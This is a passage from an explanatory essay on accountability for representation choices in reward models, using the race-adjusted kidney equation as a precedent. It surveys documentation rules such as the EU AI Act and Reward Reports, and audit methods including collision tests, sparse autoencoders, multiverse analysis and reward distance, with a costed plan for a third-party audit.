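Some people also continue to use the old equations. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and US pharmacy organizations were still calling for a switch to race-free eGFR in medication decisions.

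Liability remains in dispute. Anthony Randall, a Black patient on the waiting list, sued Cedars-Sinai Medical Center and the United Network for Organ Sharing, the nonprofit that administered the transplant network, over the adjustment. In *Anthony Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed part of the case. In February 2026, a judge was considering whether it could proceed as a class action, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026). The nonprofit has argued that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. This is the problem of many hands again, since one organization set the threshold and others chose the equation.

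### Why a correction was possible

The race term was unusually easy to see. WHYY notes that many laboratory reports printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, so any doctor or student could see the term's effect. Staff could also undo it by recalculating an old result without the adjustment. The transplant network had a list of the people affected and could give orders to every program. It could also restore some of what patients had lost by crediting them with waiting time, which counts toward priority.

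Reward models have few of these advantages. A user doesn't see how a model with a different tokenizer or base model would have answered. Nobody keeps a list of people who would have gotten better answers from such a model, and developers can't recalculate the results without retraining. Even with these advantages, the kidney correction began more than 20 years after the equation changed, so making a feature visible doesn't ensure that anyone will question it.

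Most of the people who made the correction had not introduced the race term. The task force and the transplant network didn't need to establish who was to blame for introducing it in 1999 before they acted. An organization that maintains a reward model could likewise accept a duty to explain and repair choices it inherited.

### What developers have to write down

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring a record of representation choices. Its *Annex IV* requires developers of high-risk AI systems to document "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", along with their assumptions about the people the system is meant to be used on. They must also state what the system is designed to optimize, how they labeled the data, and how they used or modified any pretrained systems from other companies.

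For a system like Amsterdam's welfare model, this could cover why the city left out nationality and what it meant by "investigation-worthy". But the annex doesn't name features, tokenizers or state abstraction, so developers can omit choices they don't consider "key". The documentation is for regulators, and the people affected have no general right to read it. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and welfare, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

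Most chatbots fall under separate rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. Under Annex XI of the Act, their developers must document similar information, including key design choices and what the model is designed to optimize, and regulators can request it. Companies that build on the model receive a shorter description, which includes the maximum size of its inputs. From this, the Indian hospital could learn how much text the chatbot can process, but not how much the reward model could process during training.

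The United States has no general equivalent. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including the types of labels and any cleaning or modification. Another requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither requires developers to explain why they chose a particular representation. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* proposes Reward Reports, a form of documentation that would focus on what a system optimizes, but they are voluntary.

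Some laboratories publish the values they want their models to have. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, explains whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude goes a little further, saying that the company has to decide which traits to shape deliberately and which to leave to the training data and the model's generalization, and that leaving traits alone is also a choice for which it is responsible. But neither document explains how a tokenizer, base model or rating form affects what the model learns from approval. Users can cite these documents to object to a principle, but can't learn from them who decided how it extends to cases that nobody rated.

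### Whether engineers could have known

Engineers might object that they can't foresee such effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists knowledge among the usual conditions for moral responsibility, along with a causal connection and the freedom to act otherwise. People generally excuse someone who could not have known that her action would lead to harm. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that as people lose the ability to predict and control what machines do, a "responsibility gap" opens, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. The objection is strongest for choices like random seeds, because no engineer can tell in advance which responses a seed will favor.

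For other choices, the excuse weakens as knowledge spreads. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released one of the first computer worms, which copied itself much faster than he had expected. His surprise may have been a reasonable excuse then, but it wouldn't be now. Developers who chose a tokenizer before 2023 could perhaps say they didn't know how unequally it treated languages, but Petrov and colleagues published the figures that year, and anyone can now repeat the count. Christian and colleagues published similar findings for base models in 2026. An engineer can now know that two base models may rank values differently, and that she should compare them, even if she can't predict that "freedom" will beat "love".

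But no one could meet a duty to check everything. Widder and Nafus criticize ethics checklists written as if each developer could survey the whole system. They would base responsibility on the working relationships that developers have or could build. The reward model's trainer can't foresee every hospital that might use her model, but she can state which languages she tested and give users a way to report problems. If the hospital then reports the missing warnings, she can no longer say she didn't know about them.

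Cooper and colleagues also point to strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if nobody proves it was at fault. This avoids the argument about foresight and puts the cost on those best placed to prevent the harm. It works less well when the harm is hard to identify. A patient who took a dangerous dose because a warning was missing can show a court an injury, but a user whose chatbot's advice consistently favors independence over family probably can't, and she may never learn that a different base model would have led to different advice.

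## How an audit can reveal representation choices

Users can't see what another representation choice would have changed, but an auditor sometimes can, depending on what the developer is willing to share.

| What the auditor can use | Method | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Reading or completing a Reward Report | Which choices the developers recorded, and why they made them |
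| Scores for any input | Collision test | Which differences people care about but the score ignores |
| The approval data or the network's internal state | Inspection | Which qualities raters rewarded and which features affect the score |
| The data, the training code and enough computing power | Multiverse analysis | Which verdicts would change under other choices |

### What developers write down

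Auditing documents requires the least access. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposed a standard form for describing any system that optimizes a reward, including systems that developers keep retraining. The form's six sections cover the system's basic details, its goal, the people and institutions it affects, and its implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Developers also keep a changelog of each change to the system and the reason for it.

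Four of the fields bear directly on representation:

- "Environment details" describes the states, observations and actions, and what the designers left outside the system.
- "Measurement details" explains how developers measure the inputs and the reward.
- "Engineering tricks" lists design elements with a surprisingly strong effect, such as how developers scale the inputs.
- "Offline evaluations" compares, where possible, how the system behaves under other definitions of its states, observations and actions.

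With help from Meta's team, Gilbert and colleagues completed the form for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in August 2022. The report is most informative about approval data. Users who disliked a reply could call it spam, off topic, rude, nonsensical or "other", so no specific option covered a reply that was accurate and on topic but off-putting. Users reacted positively only about 4% of the time, and Gilbert and colleagues warn that such sparse feedback may come mainly from exceptionally good or bad replies.

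The report's fields on representation contain much less. The "environment details" field mentions only that people use the chatbot online, on personal computers, and the "engineering tricks" field is blank. The offline evaluations compare BlenderBot 3 with other chatbots, but not with versions of itself that represent conversations differently.

A second example in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* is more revealing, although the deployment is hypothetical. A system recommends speeds to self-driving cars near a freeway exit, and residents' complaints reveal that it slows down diesel vehicles. The report lists the system's inputs as speeds, lanes and gaps between vehicles, so a careful reader could have noticed before any complaint that the system had no input for vehicle type. The report also gives the step length, 0.2 seconds, and the discount factor, 0.999. From these, a reader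 can work out that a reward loses half its weight in a little over two minutes, and can check whether that still holds after someone changes the step length.

There is little sign that companies use Reward Reports, and none appears to have published one for its own system. Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, part of an online course, teaches the form but notes that "the burden of documentation falls on the public" because companies build the most influential systems in private. The Reward Reports website has advertised for interns to help write more reports.

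Outsiders lack the information to complete the form. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, doesn't report how much human preference data Google collected for Gemini or whether Google filtered it. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert notes that laboratories normally keep their instructions to raters private, and he calls the link from approval data to behavior "largely unaudited". Even a complete report covers only what its writers recognized as choices, so an engineer who never thought of noise won't record that she left it out.

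### Pairs that the model scores alike

An auditor who can submit inputs and read the scores doesn't have to rely on the engineers' memory. In a collision test, the auditor finds pairs that the reward model can't tell apart and asks people whether they differ. Peng, Bobu and colleagues' robot software worked in a similar way when it looked for differing demonstrations in scenes that an abstraction had merged. Reward models have no standard version of the test, but a reasonable one would go like this:

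1. Draw pairs at random from the situations the system is likely to meet.
2. Keep those with nearly equal scores, for example pairs where the Bradley–Terry formula gives each option a 48% to 52% chance of being preferred.
3. Show people the original situations instead of the features, and let them answer "equally good" or "can't compare".
4. Count the pairs in which a clear majority prefers the same option.

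Suppose an auditor tests 200 such pairs from the hospital robot, and raters clearly prefer one run in 60 of them. An estimated 30% of the model's ties then hide a difference that people care about. The 95% interval is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/200) = 0.30 ± 0.064

or about 24% to 36%.

The auditor has to decide in advance what counts as a clear majority. If ten people judge each pair and pick at random, at least eight will agree on about 11% of pairs. That would produce about 22 false alarms among 200 pairs. Requiring at least nine to agree reduces this to about four.

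The 30% is a share of ties, not of all decisions. If only 5% of the robot's choices are between tied runs, hidden differences affect about 1.5% of its choices. The 30% estimate also requires the auditor to sample pairs at random. An auditor who looks for suspicious pairs will find more faults but can't estimate how common they are.

The right fix depends on why the scores are equal. If both runs have identical features, the engineers need to add a feature. If the features differ but their effects on the score cancel out, more comparisons may correct the weights. An auditor needs to see the features as well as the scores to tell which has happened.

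A collision test can't find cases where the model confidently prefers the wrong option, since those aren't ties. It also depends on what the raters can perceive. If the hospital recorded the robot on silent video, raters would judge a loud run and a quiet one equally good, and the test would miss the problem. Auditors can look for the opposite error by checking whether the model gives different scores to things people consider equivalent, such as paraphrases. Exhaustive token search, which also needs only scores, can reveal preferences that nobody thought to test.

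### Reading the data and the network

An auditor who has the approval data can study what raters rewarded before anyone trains a model on it. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a list of numbers into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. The few nonzero entries often correspond to recognizable properties, such as "uses headers", which a person or a language model can label.

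*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) applied this tool to seven preference datasets. A few readable features contained most of the information useful for predicting raters' choices. Users of LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, tended to vote against replies that refused a request. The same feature could count for a reply in one dataset and against it in another. For example, Reddit users liked jokes, but the raters for HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpful and harmless replies, did not. If a developer pools such datasets, their relative sizes therefore influence how much the reward model favors jokes.

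The method also separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters expressed. An auditor could report, for example, that the hospital's recordings can't show what nurses think of collisions. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes another kind of summary, in which software compresses the comparisons into written principles, which language models then test.

An auditor with access to the trained network can inspect its internal features. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* searches a 7-billion-parameter reward model for the features that most raise or lower its score. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from directions related to preferences, which should make it easier to see what the score depends on.

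However, readable descriptions can leave out a great deal. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model list reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condense them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth". They found a direction for each dimension in the 4,096 numbers that another network computes from a text. They tested the dimensions with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose movies. Models limited to ten named dimensions predicted a person's other choices better than those limited to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for movies.

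For chatbot responses, though, 15 named dimensions covered only 6% of the variation, about a seventh of what the best 15 directions could cover. Raters may not care about most of the remaining 94%, but a reward model can still use it.

People's agreement with a description of their preferences is weak evidence that it is accurate. In the movie experiment, some participants could delete inferences about their tastes that they thought were wrong. They preferred the edited profiles, but these predicted their choices no better than the unedited ones. An auditor should therefore test whether a description predicts new choices, as well as ask raters whether it sounds like them.

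### Training the alternatives

The most direct way to learn how a representation choice affected a model is to change the choice and retrain. Lu and colleagues did this for sepsis treatment, changing one choice at a time. Multiverse analysis covers every combination of reasonable choices, so it can also identify choices that matter only in combination. Psychologists introduced the method in 2016, after failures to reproduce published findings had drawn attention to the many defensible ways to prepare the same data.

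Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted multiverse analysis to machine learning. Their models used US census data to predict which low-income people under 65 have public health insurance. They identified nine design decisions, including whether to use race and sex as features, how to group ages and incomes, and which type of model to train. Each decision had two to five options, and they trained a model for each of the 61,440 combinations.

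They then measured how differently each model treated racial groups. For each group, they calculated how often the model correctly predicted coverage for people who had it and how often it wrongly predicted coverage for people who didn't. The fairness gap is the largest difference between any two groups on either rate. It ranges from 0, where both rates are the same for all groups, to 1.

Across the 61,440 models, the gap ranged from 0 to 1 and was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.19). The extreme values probably exaggerate how differently the models treated most people, because the smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the data, and a few errors in such a small group can produce a gap of 1.

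The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in the gap came from each decision and each combination of decisions.

| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| How they divided the data into training and test sets | 37.5% |
| That division combined with the cutoff for predicting coverage | 31.3% |
| The cutoff alone | 8.1% |
| The other 508 decisions and combinations | about 23% |

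How the researchers divided the data mattered most, which few engineers would have guessed. Since the division also determines whom they tested the models on, some of its effect may lie in the measurement rather than the models. The choices closest to representation had little effect on their own. Leaving out race or sex, grouping ages, grouping incomes and encoding categories appeared in the top ten only in combination with other decisions, and each of those combinations accounted for less than 1%. That counts against assuming that representation always matters most, but this was one prediction task, and a choice can change the predictions for many individuals without changing the gap between groups.

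The wide spread among models of similar accuracy is an example of model multiplicity, in which many models perform about equally well but differ in other ways. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models were another example, since they were almost equally accurate but often chose different responses. Engineers can't use accuracy to choose among such models, but a multiverse analysis can show which of their choices produce the differences. Because random seeds alone can cause large disagreements, an auditor also needs several copies of each design that differ only in the seed. Simson and colleagues repeated their whole analysis with five seeds and got very similar results.

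In a second analysis, Simson and colleagues kept the models fixed and varied only how they measured fairness. They could compare racial groups separately or combine all minorities into one group, leave small groups out, or test on a single county. This gave 28 ways to evaluate each model. For 94.5% of the models, the fairness gap changed by at least 0.9 depending on the method. One model had a gap of 0.64 under the original method and 0 under another. A developer could exploit this by publishing only the most flattering figure, a practice the researchers call "fairness hacking", and an auditor could publish only the most damning one.

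### How far apart two rewards are

Reward models don't come with a fairness gap, so an auditor needs another way to compare them. Subtracting one model's scores from the other's doesn't work, because adding 100 to every score or doubling all of them leaves every ranking the same. Adam Gleave and colleagues addressed this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021). Their method first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of cases and converts it to a distance:

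D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The hospital's 20-minute and 5-minute models illustrate how much the choice of cases matters. Ten minutes is worth 0.25 units of quiet in the first model and 4 units in the second. Suppose an auditor compares the models on runs that are either loud or one unit quieter, and either slow or 10 minutes faster.

| Runs in the comparison | Correlation | Distance |
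|---|---|---|
| The quieter runs are always the faster ones | 1 | 0 |
| All four combinations, equally often | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| The quieter runs are always the slower ones | −1 | 1 |

The same two models can thus appear identical or opposite, depending on which cases the auditor uses. If the auditor uses only recordings like the one the nurse judged, the distance is 0 and the disagreement stays hidden. The cases should therefore come from the situations where the system will operate, including trade-offs that raters never saw. An average over many cases can also hide a disagreement on a rare but important case, so auditors should look at individual disagreements as well as the distance.

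### An audit that a third party could run

None of these methods is enough alone, but an outside auditor with access to the approval data and training code could combine them.

1. List the representation choices from the available documents. Ask engineers, raters and people affected by the system to suggest alternatives and missing features.
2. Publish the test cases, measures and thresholds before training anything, so that nobody can select a convenient result later.
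3. Train 40 reward models on the same approval data: ten copies of the current design with different random seeds, and 30 with randomly chosen combinations of the alternatives.
4. Have all 40 models rank 10,000 realistic pairs that nobody has rated. For each choice, compare how often models with different options disagree with how often the ten copies do.
5. Ask ten people about each of 400 pairs: 200 on which the alternatives disagree most and 200 that the current model scores as ties.
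6. Inspect the features behind the largest disagreements and publish all the results.

Suppose the ten copies disagree with each other on 8% of the pairs, while models built from different base models disagree on 20%. The choice of base model then accounts for roughly 12 percentage points of the disagreement beyond chance. That choice was technical if nearly all the people asked prefer the same option however the auditor words the question, and a value judgment if they remain divided.

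The cost is moderate for small reward models. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 80,000 comparisons of responses about 1,000 tokens long, as assumed in the table, would take roughly 5 to 10 hours on a single data-center GPU. At an assumed rental price of $3 to $5 an hour, each model would cost about $15 to $50 to train.

| Item | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Two auditors for six weeks, at $100 to $150 an hour each | $48,000–$72,000 |
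| Training 40 reward models | $600–$2,000 |
| 4,000 human judgments | $750–$12,000 |
| Total | about $50,000–$86,000 |

The lower figure for judgments comes from Wojtowicz and colleagues, who paid people $3.75 for a session with 20 main choices. The higher one assumes two minutes per judgment at the top of the $28 to $90 hourly range that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports for trained annotators in five countries. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000, and an audit like this would add less than a fifth to that.

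### Limits

The number of combinations grows quickly. Six choices with three options each give 729 combinations, and 20 such choices give about 3.5 billion. Sampling helps. Simson and colleagues could identify the most important decisions almost perfectly from 1% of their 61,440 models, but that is about 614 models, far more than the 40 in this audit. Even their 1% sample ranked the minor decisions poorly, and its rank correlation with the full analysis was 0.53 for those decisions. An audit of 40 models might reveal that the base model matters a great deal and still miss a problem that arises only when a certain tokenizer is combined with a certain length cap.

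Some alternatives also need too much computation to train. A new tokenizer requires a new base model, and pretraining one of this size on 15 trillion tokens takes more than 90,000 times as much computation as fitting the reward model. Auditors therefore have to test tokenizers on much smaller models or compare existing base models, which differ in many ways besides the tokenizer.

Access is a harder obstacle. Developers rarely release the reward models behind their chatbots, and Lambert notes that contracts for human data often restrict its publication. An outsider can still question the finished chatbot, but its answers reflect its own base model and later training as well as the reward model. The developer could run the auditor's code privately and return only the results, but the auditor would have to trust that the developer used the real data and model. Existing legal duties mostly concern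 documents, from which an auditor can't learn what effect a different choice would have had.

The auditor also makes representation choices by deciding which alternatives are reasonable, which cases are realistic and whose answers count. If nobody suggests noise as a feature, all 40 versions of the hospital robot will ignore it, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring. Simson and colleagues acknowledge that their backgrounds, all in Western institutions, influenced which decisions they examined. Inviting patients and night staff to propose alternatives makes such gaps less likely, but the auditor can't know that the list is complete.

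Finally, an audit can show that a choice matters, but not which option is right. Lu and colleagues made this point about their sepsis tests, since they had no correct treatment policy to compare with. Simson and colleagues warn developers against simply picking the combination with the best fairness score, and recommend weighing the results with practical and ethical considerations. If the audit shows that counting a kidney patient's dependents changes who gets the kidney, the hospital still has to decide whether to count them.
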